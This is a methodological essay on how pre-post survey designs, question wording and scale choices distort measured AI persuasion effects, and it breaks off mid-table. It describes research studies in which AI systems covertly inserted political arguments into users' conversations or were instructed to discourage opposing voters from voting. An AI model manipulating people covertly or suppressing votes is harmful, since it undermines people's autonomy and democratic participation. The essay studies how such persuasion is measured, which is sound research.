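In ordinary conversation, people who repeat a question usually want a different or fuller answer. Tourangeau and Rasinski suggest that survey respondents likewise read a later question as a request for something new. In one survey, fewer people called themselves "very happy" overall when they had just answered a question about their marriage, perhaps because they thought the general question was about the rest of their lives. Similarly, someone who hears an AI argue for net zero and then sees the same three questions again may conclude that the researchers want an opinion of the arguments.

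Asking a question a second time may invite people to revise their first answer, which McDonald and Hanmer call the "opportunity to revise" hypothesis. They add that some people find it unpleasant to disagree, and that others have an opinion about the argument but can express it only through the policy question. The hypothesis predicts that repeating a question inflates the effect, and two experiments by McDonald and Hanmer favour it over the opposite prediction, that people stick to their first answer. A control group doesn't solve the problem, because its members have heard nothing new about the policy and have little reason to revise. Responding to the invitation overlaps with guessing what the researchers hope to find, but people can revise their answers without wanting to please anyone.

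The invitation to revise raises the estimate, while anchoring and consistency pressure lower it, so these effects may partly cancel. A pre-post study and a post-only study could produce the same estimate even if all three effects were present.

### Solomon's four groups

In 1949, Solomon published a design that can detect the interaction. Researchers randomly assign people to four groups, and only two of the groups answer the questions beforehand. The scores in this example are invented:

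| Group | Answers beforehand? | Conversation | Mean score afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | AI argues for the policy | 60 |
| B | Yes | AI chats about dogs | 51 |
| C | No | AI argues for the policy | 62 |
| D | No | AI chats about dogs | 50 |

The interaction is the effect among people who answered beforehand minus the effect among people who didn't:

$$I=(\bar Y_A-\bar Y_B)-(\bar Y_C-\bar Y_D)=(60-51)-(62-50)=-3$$

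Answering beforehand has reduced the measured effect from 12 points to 9, by raising the control group's score by 1 point (B compared with D) and lowering the persuaded group's by 2 (A compared with C). A researcher who compared only the average for everyone who answered beforehand (55.5) with the average for everyone who didn't (56) might wrongly conclude that the first questions hardly mattered.

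Campbell and Stanley analyse the four final scores in this way and leave out the first scores. They admire the design but doubt that it usually justifies more than twice the effort of a post-only study. The design's other limitation is that $I$ combines all the mechanisms. A value of −3 could come from 3 points of anchoring, or from 8 points of consistency pressure and 5 points of revision in the opposite direction.

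The interaction is also much harder to detect than the effect. With $N$ people in two equal groups and a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the variance of the estimated effect is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N/2}+\frac{\sigma^2}{N/2}=\frac{4\sigma^2}{N}$$

The interaction uses four means, each from only a quarter of the people, so its variance is

$$4\times\frac{\sigma^2}{N/4}=\frac{16\sigma^2}{N}$$

Detecting an interaction as large as the effect therefore takes four times as many people. The required sample is also inversely proportional to the square of the interaction's size, so an interaction one third as large as the effect takes 4 × 3² = 36 times as many. With a standard deviation of 30 and 80% power, a post-only study needs about 350 people to detect a 9-point effect. A four-group study needs about 12,500 to detect a 3-point interaction and about 113,000 for a 1-point one.

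Adjusting for first answers helps less than it does in an ordinary pre-post study, because half the people haven't given any. If the two answers correlate at 0.9, the required sample falls from 12,500 people to about 7,500, or to about 6,500 if researchers put 70% of people in the groups that answer only once. A pre-post study with the same correlation would need fewer than 70 people to detect the 9-point effect itself. So a study can be more than large enough to show that an AI persuades people but too small to show whether the first questions distorted the result.

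The early findings of no interaction are weak evidence for the same reason. Four equal groups totalling 203 people, the size of the 1980 experiment, would give 80% power only for an interaction of at least about 0.8 standard deviations, or 24 points on this scale. *Solomon's four group design*, in the CBU statistics Wiki, starts its analysis by testing for the interaction. If researchers find none and then pool all four groups, they are using an insensitive test to choose which estimate to trust, a problem Liu and Zhang describe in within-subject experiments.

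### What is different about AI conversations

AI experiments often fix the first answer in people's minds more firmly than ordinary surveys do. Writing a justification, as people do in the Hackenburg experiments, takes more effort than moving a slider and leaves their reasons fresh in memory. According to the accounts of consistency and retrieval above, this should make people less likely to change their answers. The later request to explain a change in score may also affect people who return for another experiment. They may stay close to their first answer to avoid explaining a change, or take the request as a sign that the researchers expect a change.

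The AI can also bring up the first answer during the conversation if researchers pass it on, as Costello and colleagues did. In a four-group study, if the people who don't answer beforehand get an AI that has no information about their views, $I$ will mix the psychological effect of answering with the effect of the AI having the answer. To isolate the psychological effect, researchers would have to withhold the first answers from the AI in every group.

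An AI can respond to some people's reasons more often than others'. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) studied spoken conversations between UK participants and GPT-4o about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. They randomly assigned GPT-4o to take one side, the other, or to have no instructions about which side to take. A control group instead recorded a short statement of their own views. When GPT-4o argued that feminism had not gone far enough, it engaged with the person's stated reasons in 85% of conversations. When it argued that feminism had gone too far, it did so in 52% of conversations overall and in 24.5% of those with people who disagreed with it.

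If an AI's reminders of what people said earlier make them defend that position, or provoke some of them into abandoning it, the pressure will differ between the two sides of the argument. Part of a difference in measured persuasion could then come from how often the AI gave these reminders. However, the study was not about consistency pressure, and discussing someone's reasons is not the same as quoting their rating.

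The time between answers is also short, about nine minutes in the Hackenburg experiments and ten in the voice study. In the voice study's control group, first and second answers correlated at 0.94. By the formula in the previous section, adjusting for the first answer therefore reduces the required sample to about 12% of what a post-only study needs. But a correlation this high would appear whether people had stable opinions or remembered their first answers, and these participants had also just stated their views aloud.

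### Reducing the influence of the first answer

Frantzi and colleagues took two precautions against anchoring. They measured the attitude with a single question, so that participants would not commit themselves repeatedly before the conversation, and they asked it alongside two distractor questions about social media and climate change. Both precautions are plausible, but everyone received the same questions, so the experiment can't show whether either worked. A single question is usually less precise than several, though the 0.94 correlation suggests that the loss of precision was small in this study.

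Jordan and colleagues repeated six political science experiments with a total of 13,163 Americans and randomly varied how far apart the two measurements were. They concluded that asking twice is suitable even when the questions have to be close together. This is reassuring for studies that take only a few minutes, but Jordan and colleagues' treatments were short pieces of information and changes of wording, and no participant had to defend their first answer in writing.

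Some experimental evidence also supports changing the question's wording between the two measurements, since the 1980 study found sensitisation only when the questionnaires were identical. Change scores would be hard to interpret if the two questions differed, but the regression adjustment would still work, because it requires only a first measure that predicts the second. Tourangeau and Rasinski also cite an experiment in which labelling every point on the scale removed the influence of an earlier ranking task. It is less clear whether labels would weaken the influence of a person's own earlier rating.

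Other changes would be easy to make but were not tested in the studies described here. Researchers could stop displaying the first score, ask for the written justification after the final answer, and keep the rating out of the AI's instructions. They could also ask the first question days earlier. *Unfreezing attitudes* proposes an experiment that includes such a group, to test whether the involvement caused by a first questionnaire fades. A longer gap gives people time to forget their first answers, but some will drop out, and the correlation between first and second answers will probably fall.

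Leaving out the first attitude question removes its influence but reduces precision. Researchers can recover some of that precision by asking about party and related issues instead, but those questions can also affect later answers. Tourangeau and Rasinski found that people who had answered four questions about women's rights, scattered among unrelated ones, were more supportive of legal abortion than people who had answered four about traditional values.

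## Experiments that compared the two designs directly

Whether to ask about attitudes before the treatment depends on how much doing so changes the measured effect. Researchers can test this by randomly assigning participants to answer the question either only after the treatment or both before and after it. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, did this in six political science experiments, two with students and four with members of online panels. Asking twice made the estimates much more precise, and the effects did not differ significantly between the designs. They estimate that a study needs about 1,000 people to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations if it asks once, and 200 to 600 if it asks twice, depending on how strongly the two answers correlate.

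Clifford and colleagues advised researchers to measure attitudes both before and after treatment whenever possible. Jordan and colleagues counted at least 88 studies that, by January 2025, had cited their paper solely to justify this design.

But the six experiments, which produced roughly 8,000 answers in total, could easily have missed a modest distortion. If the true effects averaged 0.4 standard deviations and asking twice shrank them by a fifth, the researchers would have had about a 54% chance of detecting the difference. This assumes that each design supplied half of the answers and that first and second answers correlated at 0.7.

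### Smaller effects in a larger replication

Jordan and colleagues repeated the comparison in the summer of 2024 with 13,163 Americans, each of whom took part in six short experiments. For each person, two experiments chosen at random ran post-only and the other four ran with repeated questions. The researchers chose experiments with large known effects because it is hard to see whether a tiny effect has shrunk. They ran all six on three survey panels: AmeriSpeak, which recruits members by random sampling, and Prolific and Lucid, which people join by choice.

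The table shows how much larger or smaller the measured effect was when people answered twice.

| Topic | What the researchers varied | AmeriSpeak | Prolific | Lucid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign aid | Whether people learned that it is about 1% of the budget | −26.1% | −38.6% | −12.0% |
| Importing prescription drugs | Whether people learned which party favours it | −56.0% | −25.1% | −30.4% |
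| Genetically modified organisms | Favourable or unfavourable information | −20.2% | −9.7% | −14.2% |
| Spending on poverty | "Assistance to the poor" or "welfare" | −21.3% | −33.1% | −20.0% |
| Affirmative action | For women or for racial minorities | −17.3% | −43.2% | −15.0% |
| Opioid clinic | Two miles away or a quarter of a mile | −10.8% | +76.5% | +7.6% |

The effect was smaller among people who answered twice in 16 of the 18 comparisons. On Prolific, for example, the foreign aid information raised support by 11.1 points out of 100 among people who answered once and by 6.8 points among those who answered twice. If increases and reductions had been equally likely, 16 or more reductions would occur about once in 1,500 tries. Only five of the 16 reductions were statistically significant on their own, so a researcher who ran one of these experiments would probably have concluded that asking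 twice was harmless. Pooling all 18 comparisons, Jordan and colleagues estimate that asking twice shrinks effects by 20.0%, with a 95% confidence interval from 11.5% to 28.5%.

The experiments on foreign aid, drug imports and genetically modified organisms are the most relevant to AI persuasion because they have the same pre-post structure and regression adjustment as the Hackenburg studies. All nine comparisons showed a reduction, with a pooled figure of 21.0%. The average influence of the earlier question evidently differed between the treatment and control groups, although Liu and Zhang suggest that it may plausibly be equal in both, and so cancel out, when everyone has answered the same question beforehand.

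The other three experiments are within-subject, so people in the repeated version answered both wordings. Their pooled reduction is 14.9% and not statistically significant. The clinic experiment on Prolific accounts for most of the uncertainty. The clinic's distance changed support by 7.1 points among people who answered once and by 12.6 among people who saw both distances (p = 0.004). The same gap did not appear on the other two panels, as it should have if a quarter of a mile sounds closer to someone who has just considered two miles. Without the Prolific clinic result, the within-subject reduction is 22.7%.

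Liu and Zhang's reanalysis supports the within-subject figure using a different method. Among only the people who had answered both wordings, they compared the effect in first answers with the effect in both answers pooled. Based on the average gap they report for these experiments, the pooled effect was roughly 15% smaller.

Jordan and colleagues first circulated the study in February 2025. Jordan, Trexler and Ollerenshaw (2025) restated the conclusions that April in *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research*, and the *American Political Science Review* published the study under the new title in 2026. They have consistently recommended asking participants twice in most research because it improves precision. With equal numbers of people in each design, asking twice reduced the standard error by a median of 49.4%, and by at least 31.1% in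 every comparison. In the three pre-post experiments, the median reduction was 41.0%, which would otherwise require nearly three times as many participants.

### Spacing, samples and memory

Researchers often put the two questions at opposite ends of a survey so that people forget their first answer. Jordan and colleagues tested this by putting from zero to about 20 survey items between the questions. They had predicted more distortion when the questions were close together, but found slightly more when they were far apart. Each extra item lowered the measured effect by 1.2% to 1.4% of its average size.

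The researchers regard this as negligible, and per item it is, but over ten items it comes to 12% to 14%, which isn't small compared with an average loss of 20%. Distance may have little to do with it, though, because people with a long gap had usually seen other repeated questions in the meantime and may have learned to expect them. Most participants also finished the survey within ten minutes, so the experiment can't show what happens when researchers ask the first question days earlier.

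The type of sample made little difference. The pooled reductions were 22.2% on AmeriSpeak, 14.8% on Prolific and 16.2% on Lucid, with overlapping margins of error, even though the median AmeriSpeak member had taken two surveys in the past month and the median Prolific member at least 30. Within each panel, people who took many surveys showed about the same reduction as people who took few. AI research relies heavily on Prolific, and these results give no reason to think that experienced participants are immune to the problem or especially prone to it.

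Memory may matter more. In the three pre-post experiments, the researchers asked people who had answered twice whether their view had changed since the first question. About 30% had given a different answer, and half of those said their view had stayed the same. Asking twice shrank the effect by 53.8% among people who described their own change correctly, and by 2.0% among everyone else, which is indistinguishable from zero.

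Jordan and colleagues call this result suggestive rather than strong evidence for consistency pressure or anchoring, both of which require people to remember what they said. First, the comparison is partly circular. More than four fifths of the "correct" group had accurately reported giving the same answer twice, and a group made up mostly of people whose answers didn't change will show a small effect whatever the reason. Second, the treatment made people less accurate about their own change (33.9% were wrong, compared with 29.3% in the control groups), so sorting people by accuracy undoes some of the random assignment.

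### Larger effects after successive arguments

McDonald and Hanmer found the opposite when they asked people again after each of several arguments. Campaigns and polling organisations often use this format because it lets them test many messages on the same people.

In the first experiment, 1,969 Americans gave their opinion on making Washington, D.C. a state. Each person was randomly assigned to one of five groups. Three groups were post-only and answered once. One of these read no argument, one read that D.C. residents pay federal taxes, and one read that D.C. officials have had corruption scandals before answering. People in the other two groups answered first, then read both arguments in random order and answered again after each one.

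The second experiment had the same structure and asked 2,002 people whether the US government should negotiate lower drug prices. One argument, that this would save people money, barely moved opinion in either design, since about 95% were already in favour. The other argument was that negotiation could limit access to new drugs. The effects below are percentage-point changes in the share of people in favour.

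| Argument | Asked once | Asked again after each argument |
|---|---|---|
| D.C. residents pay federal taxes | +5.6 | +9.5 |
| D.C. officials have had corruption scandals | −2.2 | −9.2 |
| Negotiation could limit access to new drugs | −23 | −51 |

A campaign relying on the post-only results would expect 72% of people to support negotiation after hearing the argument about access, but the figure was 42% with the repeated questions. The difference between the designs is statistically significant for this argument (p < 0.01) but not for the taxes argument (p = 0.31) or, at the usual 0.05 threshold, for the corruption argument (p = 0.07). With about 400 people in each post-only group, the margin of error on either D.C. effect was around 7 points, so those two results are weak evidence by themselves, and the evidence for enlarged effects comes mainly from the drug-price result.

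### Why the findings differ

Clifford and colleagues' null result is compatible with Jordan and colleagues' 20% reduction, because Clifford and colleagues' study was smaller and had limited power to detect a reduction of that size. Its foreign aid experiment did show some attenuation. McDonald and Hanmer's result needs another explanation, because chance is unlikely to make a real 20% reduction look like a doubling.

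One difference is that McDonald and Hanmer's repeated groups had no control condition. The researchers measured each effect as a change from people's own first answers, and nobody answered the question again without reading an argument, so the estimates included any drift caused by being asked again. But drift can't fully explain the results. In the D.C. experiment, the extra movement was upward after the favourable argument and downward after the unfavourable one, whereas a general drift would have gone the same way both times.

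The kind of treatment probably matters too. An argument gives participants a reason to change their minds, whereas a change in question wording does not. Someone who has just rated spending on "welfare" and then sees a question about "assistance to the poor" may notice that the two are nearly the same and match their answers. Of the three pre-post experiments, Jordan and colleagues' experiment on genetically modified organisms comes closest to using an argument. The effect still shrank there, by about 15% on average, but this was the smallest reduction of the three. With so few experiments, that ordering could easily be chance.

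The number of arguments may also matter. People who read two opposing arguments and answer after each may be especially likely to rate the latest argument instead of the policy, because their general view hasn't had time to change twice. Carryover would have worked against McDonald and Hanmer's finding, because anyone still influenced by the first argument when they read the opposing one should have moved less from their starting point. So the format seems to have encouraged people to exaggerate by enough to outweigh the carryover. McDonald and Hanmer also put nothing between the repeated questions, and they limit their conclusions to this kind of message testing.

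### When the bias outweighs the precision

An estimate can miss the true effect because it is biased or because it is noisy. Statisticians combine the two in the mean squared error, the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth, which equals the variance plus the square of the bias. Let $\tau$ be the true effect in standard deviations and $a$ the share of it that disappears when people answer twice. With the correlation $\rho$, the total sample $N$ and the variances from the earlier section,

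$$\text{MSE}_{\text{post}}=\frac{4}{N}\qquad\qquad \text{MSE}_{\text{pre-post}}=\frac{4(1-\rho^2)}{N}+a^2\tau^2$$

More participants reduce the noise in both designs, but they do nothing to the last term. Setting the two expressions equal gives the sample size above which the post-only estimate is more accurate on average:

$$N^*=\frac{4\rho^2}{a^2\tau^2}$$

With a correlation of 0.8, about what the precision gains in Jordan and colleagues' pre-post experiments imply, the crossover points are:

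| True effect (standard deviations) | 5% attenuation | 10% attenuation | 20% attenuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 102,400 | 25,600 | 6,400 |
| 0.2 | 25,600 | 6,400 | 1,600 |
| 0.36 | 7,900 | 1,980 | 490 |
| 0.5 | 4,100 | 1,020 | 260 |

Jordan and colleagues ran a simulation that agrees well with the formula. They assumed a true effect of 0.2 standard deviations, an attenuation of 20% and a standard error half as large when people answer twice. With about 400 people, the pre-post estimate was off by 0.052 on average and the post-only estimate by 0.079. With about 1,600 people, the average errors were nearly equal, at 0.041 for pre-post and 0.040 for post-only.

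Researchers who only want to know whether an effect exists should care less about attenuation. What counts for them is the size of the estimate relative to its standard error, and asking twice multiplies this ratio by

$$\frac{1-a}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}$$

With 20% attenuation and a correlation of 0.8 between answers before and after treatment, the ratio of the expected effect to its standard error is 1.33 times (0.8/0.6) as large in the pre-post design as in the post-only design, at any sample size. At that attenuation, the pre-post design is better at detecting effects as long as the correlation is above 0.6. In the simulation with 400 people, it detected the effect 89% of the time, compared with 52% for the post-only design.

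Asking twice is also better when effects are small. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment in which an AI platform worked arguments about universal basic income into its users' ordinary conversations. Even among participants who trusted the platform, the effect was only 0.06 standard deviations. For an effect of that size, if asking twice shrinks the estimate by 20% and the two answers have a correlation of 0.8, the post-only design is more accurate only with more than 17,800 people.

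The large survey experiments on AI persuasion are above the crossover sample size. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested the effect of telling people that a chatbot intends to persuade them, and participants' first answers on a 0–100 scale had a standard deviation of about 26. With that standard deviation, an effect of 0.36 standard deviations is about 9 points, which is less than Hackenburg and colleagues measured for the strongest models. If attenuation is 20%, the crossover for an effect of this size is at about 490 people, and the Hackenburg experiments had tens of thousands.

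Suppose 10,000 people take part, the true effect is 12 points, the standard deviation is 30 and people's pre and post answers correlate at 0.9. The estimate from a post-only study would average 12 points, with a margin of error of 1.2. The estimate from a pre-post study with 20% attenuation would average 9.6 points, with a margin of error of 0.5. The pre-post study would be more precise, but its confidence interval would almost never contain the true effect.

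If the effects of two AI models shrink by the same proportion, the gap between them shrinks by that proportion too. A true gap of 2 points would become 1.6, a bias of only 0.4. With a standard deviation of 30 and a correlation of 0.8, the post-only design becomes more accurate only when the two models' groups contain a total of more than 14,400 people. Ratios don't change, so the 27% gain that Hackenburg and colleagues found from telling a model to concentrate on facts would be unaffected.

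However, this depends on the attenuation being equal across models. If two models each truly moved people by 12 points, but the attenuation were 25% for one and 15% for the other, a pre-post study would show a false gap of 1.2 points. The crossover would then be at 1,600 people.

### How far this carries over to AI conversations

No AI conversation experiment appears to have randomly assigned some participants to state their attitudes before the conversation and others not to. Researchers usually ask everyone. Hackenburg and colleagues did so, as did Frantzi and colleagues, and *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports initial attitudes for all three of its groups. In the studies described in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), all participants stated a belief, then some read a warning, and all talked to a persuasive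 model. These experiments can't show how much asking beforehand matters, because everyone was asked.

The closest evidence therefore comes from the three pre-post experiments by Jordan and colleagues. Like the Hackenburg studies, they had a control group and a single treatment between the two answers, and one of the three samples came from Prolific. The effects were also similar in size, mostly between 0.2 and 0.65 standard deviations. If GPT-4o's measured effect of 11.8 points had been reduced by the same 20%, the effect on people who hadn't answered beforehand would be 14.8 points, or between 13.3 and 16.5 at the ends of Jordan and colleagues' confidence interval.

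That correction is only illustrative, since an AI conversation differs from these treatments in ways that could raise or lower the figure. A conversation takes longer than reading a sentence or two, which gives people more time to forget an exact number, and sliders record small changes of mind that Jordan and colleagues' short lists of options would miss. But people in the Hackenburg experiments had to defend their first answer in writing, which probably made it harder to abandon.

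An AI conversation also presents one argument after another, as in McDonald and Hanmer's experiments, which could enlarge the effect. But the AI usually argues for one side throughout, and the researchers ask again only once, at the end. In a study with a control group, asking twice therefore seems more likely to shrink the effect somewhat than to inflate it, but the evidence is not enough to estimate by how much. Jordan and colleagues also make an exception for especially sensitive topics, where being asked twice may lead people to hide their views. Some of the issues that researchers give to chatbots may be that sensitive.

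Solomon's four-group design would provide a direct test, and the largest research groups could afford it. Under the earlier calculation's assumptions, with 70% of people answering only once, detecting a 20% reduction in a 12-point effect would take about 10,100 people. Researchers could then estimate the overall effect size from the people who answered once, and use the people who answered twice for finer comparisons between models.

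## How the agreement scale shapes the size of the effect

Researchers have to turn opinions into numbers, whether they ask participants once or twice. The wording of the question, the answer options and the unit used to report the result can all make the same change of mind look larger or smaller.

### Agreeing with any statement

An agreement scale presents a statement, such as "net zero would be good for the economy", and asks how far people agree. Some people tend to agree with statements regardless of their content, which survey researchers call acquiescence. They may be reluctant to contradict a questionnaire that seems authoritative. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a 1999 estimate by the psychologist Jon Krosnick that the effect is around 10%.

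Researchers can avoid the problem with an item-specific question such as "How good or bad would net zero be for the economy?", which asks about the subject directly and offers answers from "very bad" to "very good". The American National Election Study, a long-running survey of voters, had recently adopted this kind of wording when Lelkes and Weiss (2015) compared the two formats in *Much ado about acquiescence*.

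In *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options*, Saris, Revilla and colleagues (2010) found that agree-disagree questions gave lower-quality answers than comparable item-specific ones. According to the Sociometric Research Foundation's *The Choice of Response Scales*, this held in most of the countries studied, and agree-disagree scales with more than five options were no better than those with five. Saris and colleagues used a "split-ballot multitrait-multimethod" experiment, in which people answer questions on several topics in more than one format, and the formats are randomly assigned. If a person's answers on one topic match across formats, they probably reflect a real opinion. If answers on different topics resemble each other only when they share a format, the format is causing the resemblance. Researchers use these correlations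 to estimate how much of the variation in answers comes from opinions.

Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, biases an experiment less than an opinion poll, because the control group has the same tendency. It biases the estimated effect only if the conversation changes that tendency. For instance, a nine-minute conversation with a courteous chatbot might leave people more inclined to agree with whatever statement comes next.

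Suppose the true effect is 10 points and the conversation also adds 2 points of general agreeableness. Researchers then measure 12 points when the AI argues for the statement and 8 when it argues against it. Averaging over equal numbers of conversations in each direction gives the correct 10. Pairing statements on opposite sides, as Hackenburg and colleagues did with "bad idea" and "good consequences", gives the same protection, because the extra agreeableness lowers one score and raises the other. Their third question asked about support or opposition, not agreement.

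Chen and colleagues used a single agree-disagree statement on each issue, but their second experiment had the AI argue in both directions, which provides a rough check on whether the conversations made people more agreeable in general. If they had, arguing for a statement should have worked better than arguing against it on both issues. It did for all four models on in-state tuition for immigrants without legal status, but on the minimum wage, all four moved people further when they argued against the statement. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, moved opponents of a higher minimum wage by 0.41 points on the five-point scale and supporters by 0.70. Different people heard the two sides, so this doesn't rule out a small change in agreeableness, but such a change can't be the main explanation for the results.

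Statements can also make disagreement ambiguous. Someone who disagrees that the minimum wage should rise to $15 an hour may want it to stay at $7.25 or rise to $20. If an AI persuades someone who wants $20 that $15 is a reasonable compromise, the scale records a move toward higher wages, although that person now wants a smaller rise.

### Labelled options and sliders

Chen and colleagues offered five labelled answers, while Hackenburg and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 100. A coarse scale misses many small changes of mind, but it doesn't necessarily miss the average change. Suppose opinions are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and people choose the nearest of five options, which are 25 points apart. If an AI moves everyone by 5 points, only one person in five changes their answer, but each of those answers changes by 25 points, so the average change is still 5.

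This doesn't hold if responses cluster together. When most of the sample has no view on an issue and falls in the middle of the "neither agree nor disagree" range, a 5-point shift may change hardly any answers.

Rounding also adds noise. If the options are $w$ points apart, it adds a variance of about

$$\frac{w^2}{12}$$

Rounding opinions to five evenly spaced options on a 0–100 scale adds a variance of 25²/12, or about 52. If opinions have a standard deviation of 30, their variance is 900, so a study that measures them only after the treatment needs about 6% more people to make up for the coarser scale.

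A coarse scale reduces precision more in a pre-post study than in a post-only study, because adjusting for the first answer has already removed most of the other variation. If the two answers would correlate at 0.9 without rounding, rounding both to five options lowers the correlation to about 0.85, and the study needs about 54% more people for the same precision. People also round on sliders, choosing numbers like 50 or 70, but rounding to the nearest 10 raises the number of people needed by only about 9%. A slider is therefore most useful in pre-post studies, provided people use it carefully.

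On a slider, the handle's starting position can also affect the measured effect. If it starts at 50, researchers can't distinguish people who chose 50 from people who never touched it. If one person in ten leaves the handle in the middle both times, a 12-point effect appears as 10.8 points, because a tenth of the sample shows no change. Researchers can avoid this by hiding the handle until the participant clicks on the line. Starting the second slider at the participant's first answer would be worse than starting it at 50, because the participant would be anchored by seeing that answer as well as by remembering it.

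### One question or several

A question's reliability, the share of the variation in its answers that isn't noise, has a simple formula. If $\sigma_T^2$ is the variance of people's true positions and $\sigma_E^2$ the variance of the noise, then

$$\lambda=\frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2+\sigma_E^2}$$

Averaging several questions raises reliability because accidental errors partly cancel. For $k$ equally good questions with independent errors, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average:

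$$\lambda_k=\frac{k\lambda}{1+(k-1)\lambda}$$

If three questions each have a reliability of 0.7, their combined reliability is 0.875. The gain is smaller if the errors are correlated, for example because respondents rush through all three on the same screen.

Random noise doesn't change the expected size of a raw effect. Some people overshoot and others undershoot, and both groups do so equally. But noise does widen the spread of answers, and researchers divide by that spread to get a standardised effect. Suppose an AI moves people by 9 points and their true positions have a standard deviation of 25:

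| Outcome measure | Reliability | Standard deviation of answers | Raw effect | Standardised effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One question | 0.70 | 29.9 | 9 | 0.30 |
| Average of three questions | 0.875 | 26.7 | 9 | 0.34 |
| Measure without noise | 1.00 | 25.0 | 9 | 0.36 |

In general, the standardised effect is multiplied by $\sqrt{\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the reliability of the scale. The standardised effect in a study with a reliability of 0.9 could therefore be about a third larger than in one with a reliability of 0.5, even if the AI systems were equally persuasive.

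Differences in reliability could easily explain a gap between effects of 0.30 and 0.34 standard deviations, but not a thirteenfold gap like the one in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla. The paper compares its result for covert persuasion, 0.034 standard deviations, with an average of 0.45 from nine trials in which AI dialogues reduced conspiracy beliefs.

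The size of the effect also depends on how an index is standardised. Velez and colleagues asked three questions about universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. They divided each answer by that question's standard deviation and averaged the results. Dividing by the standard deviation of the average instead would give a larger effect, because an average of three imperfectly correlated answers varies less than the separate answers do. If each pair of questions correlated at 0.7, an effect of 0.36 by their method would be 0.40 when divided by the standard deviation of the average.

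### Floors and ceilings

Someone who already answers 100, the top of the scale, can't report more support, however good the AI's arguments are. If an AI strengthens everyone's support by 12 points, a person who starts at 30 moves to 42, but one who starts at 95 moves only 5 points, and one who starts at 100 doesn't move. If 40% of the sample starts at 100, the average measured effect of that 12-point shift can't exceed 7.2 points.

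The ceiling on the agreement scale is one reason an AI usually appears more persuasive when it argues against people's starting views. The strongest version in the Hackenburg experiments had a much larger effect on initial opponents than on the whole sample. Those opponents may be easier to persuade because they have heard fewer of the arguments, but they also have more room to move up the scale. In the basic income study and Chen and colleagues' second experiment, the AI argued against each person's view, which largely avoids the ceiling.

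The end of a scale can also hide movement away from it. Two people may both answer 100 when one is barely that supportive and the other would answer much higher if the scale allowed it. The same opposing argument may lower the first person's answer to 90 and leave the second person's at 100, even though the second person's support has also weakened.

Ceilings are a particular problem in elections, where many people are already certain how they will vote. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had 2,306 Americans talk to an AI that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 presidential election. Participants marked their preference on a line from 0 (Harris) to 100 (Trump) before and after three rounds of conversation. Preferences shifted by about 3 points on average, and by more among people who had initially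 favoured the candidate the AI argued against. Most of those who already favoured the AI's candidate had started at or very near that candidate's end of the line.

The researchers also asked people how likely they were to vote, and the median answer was already 100%. They instructed the AI to encourage its own candidate's supporters to vote and discourage the other candidate's. Among Trump supporters who started below 100, those who talked to the pro-Trump AI ended 4.0 points higher than those who talked to the pro-Harris AI. Among those who started at 100, the gap was 0.8 points. For Harris supporters, the gaps were 5.2 and 0.5 points. Since nobody who started at 100 could go higher, the small gaps in those groups must come from people who lowered their answers after talking to the opposing AI.

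Splitting people by their first answer also brings back regression to the mean. In Lin and colleagues' Canadian experiment, supporters of Mark Carney who started below 100 became 5.4 points more likely to vote after talking to a pro-Carney AI, while those who started at 100 became 1.2 points less likely. The same encouragement is unlikely to put off the most committed voters, but noise produces this pattern without any persuasion, because an answer of 100 can only stay the same or fall when researchers repeat the question. Among all Carney supporters, the difference between those who talked to the pro-Carney AI and those who talked to the rival AI was only 0.45 points, which is not statistically significant.

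### Moving from 100 to 98

*Nature* published the reviews of the election study and the researchers' replies under the paper's earlier title, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*. One referee pointed out that a committed supporter who moves from 100 to 98 has changed their view very little, and asked for an analysis of people whose ratings had crossed 50.

The researchers agreed that moving people at the extremes is different from moving people in the middle. In reply, they cited a separate question about what participants would do if the election were held that day, with options including Harris, Trump, another candidate and not voting. In the United States, the AI shifted these choices by about 2 percentage points. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, the shift was about 10 percentage points among people who had not initially supported the AI's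 candidate.

These are changes in shares of people, so the effect can't consist entirely of tiny concessions by committed voters. They don't show how many people changed sides, because someone who goes from not voting to voting for Harris raises Harris's share without ever having supported Trump. This may have been common in the American experiment, where the AI was also trying to affect turnout. The pro-Harris AI raised the share choosing Harris by 2.1 percentage points, and the effect didn't differ significantly between people who initially preferred Harris and those who preferred Trump. Lin and colleagues suggest that the AI mostly persuaded opponents and mobilised supporters. A table of people's choices before and after the conversation would separate persuasion from mobilisation.

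The American figures also depend on the comparison. The 2.1 points are the change from before to after the conversation among people who talked to the pro-Harris AI. The difference between that group and the people who talked to the pro-Trump AI was 3.1 points, but this combines the effects of two AIs arguing for opposing candidates. Neither figure is the effect of one AI compared with a neutral conversation.

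Two other referees, Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu, questioned the use of a single scale running from one candidate to the other. A person at 50 might like both candidates equally, dislike both or not care. They also asked whether forcing people to weigh one candidate against the other had inflated the effect. If an argument improves someone's opinion of Harris and worsens their opinion of Trump, both changes move the single answer in the same direction, whereas separate ratings would show two smaller changes.

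The researchers replied that vote choice, which didn't force this contrast, had changed "to a similar degree". This is weak evidence, because a change of three points on a scale isn't comparable to a change of two percentage points of voters. The better defence is that an election does force people to choose between candidates, as Nai and Vargiu themselves acknowledged.

### One effect in four units

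The basic income study shows how much the choice of unit matters. Besides testing covert persuasion, it included one openly persuasive conversation of the usual kind, and Velez and colleagues report the conversation's effect in three ways. Converting their five-point scale to a 0–100 scale gives a fourth. A five-point scale has four steps, each equal to 25 points on the new scale, so an effect of 0.49 steps becomes about 12 points.

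| Unit | Effect of one persuasive conversation |
|---|---|
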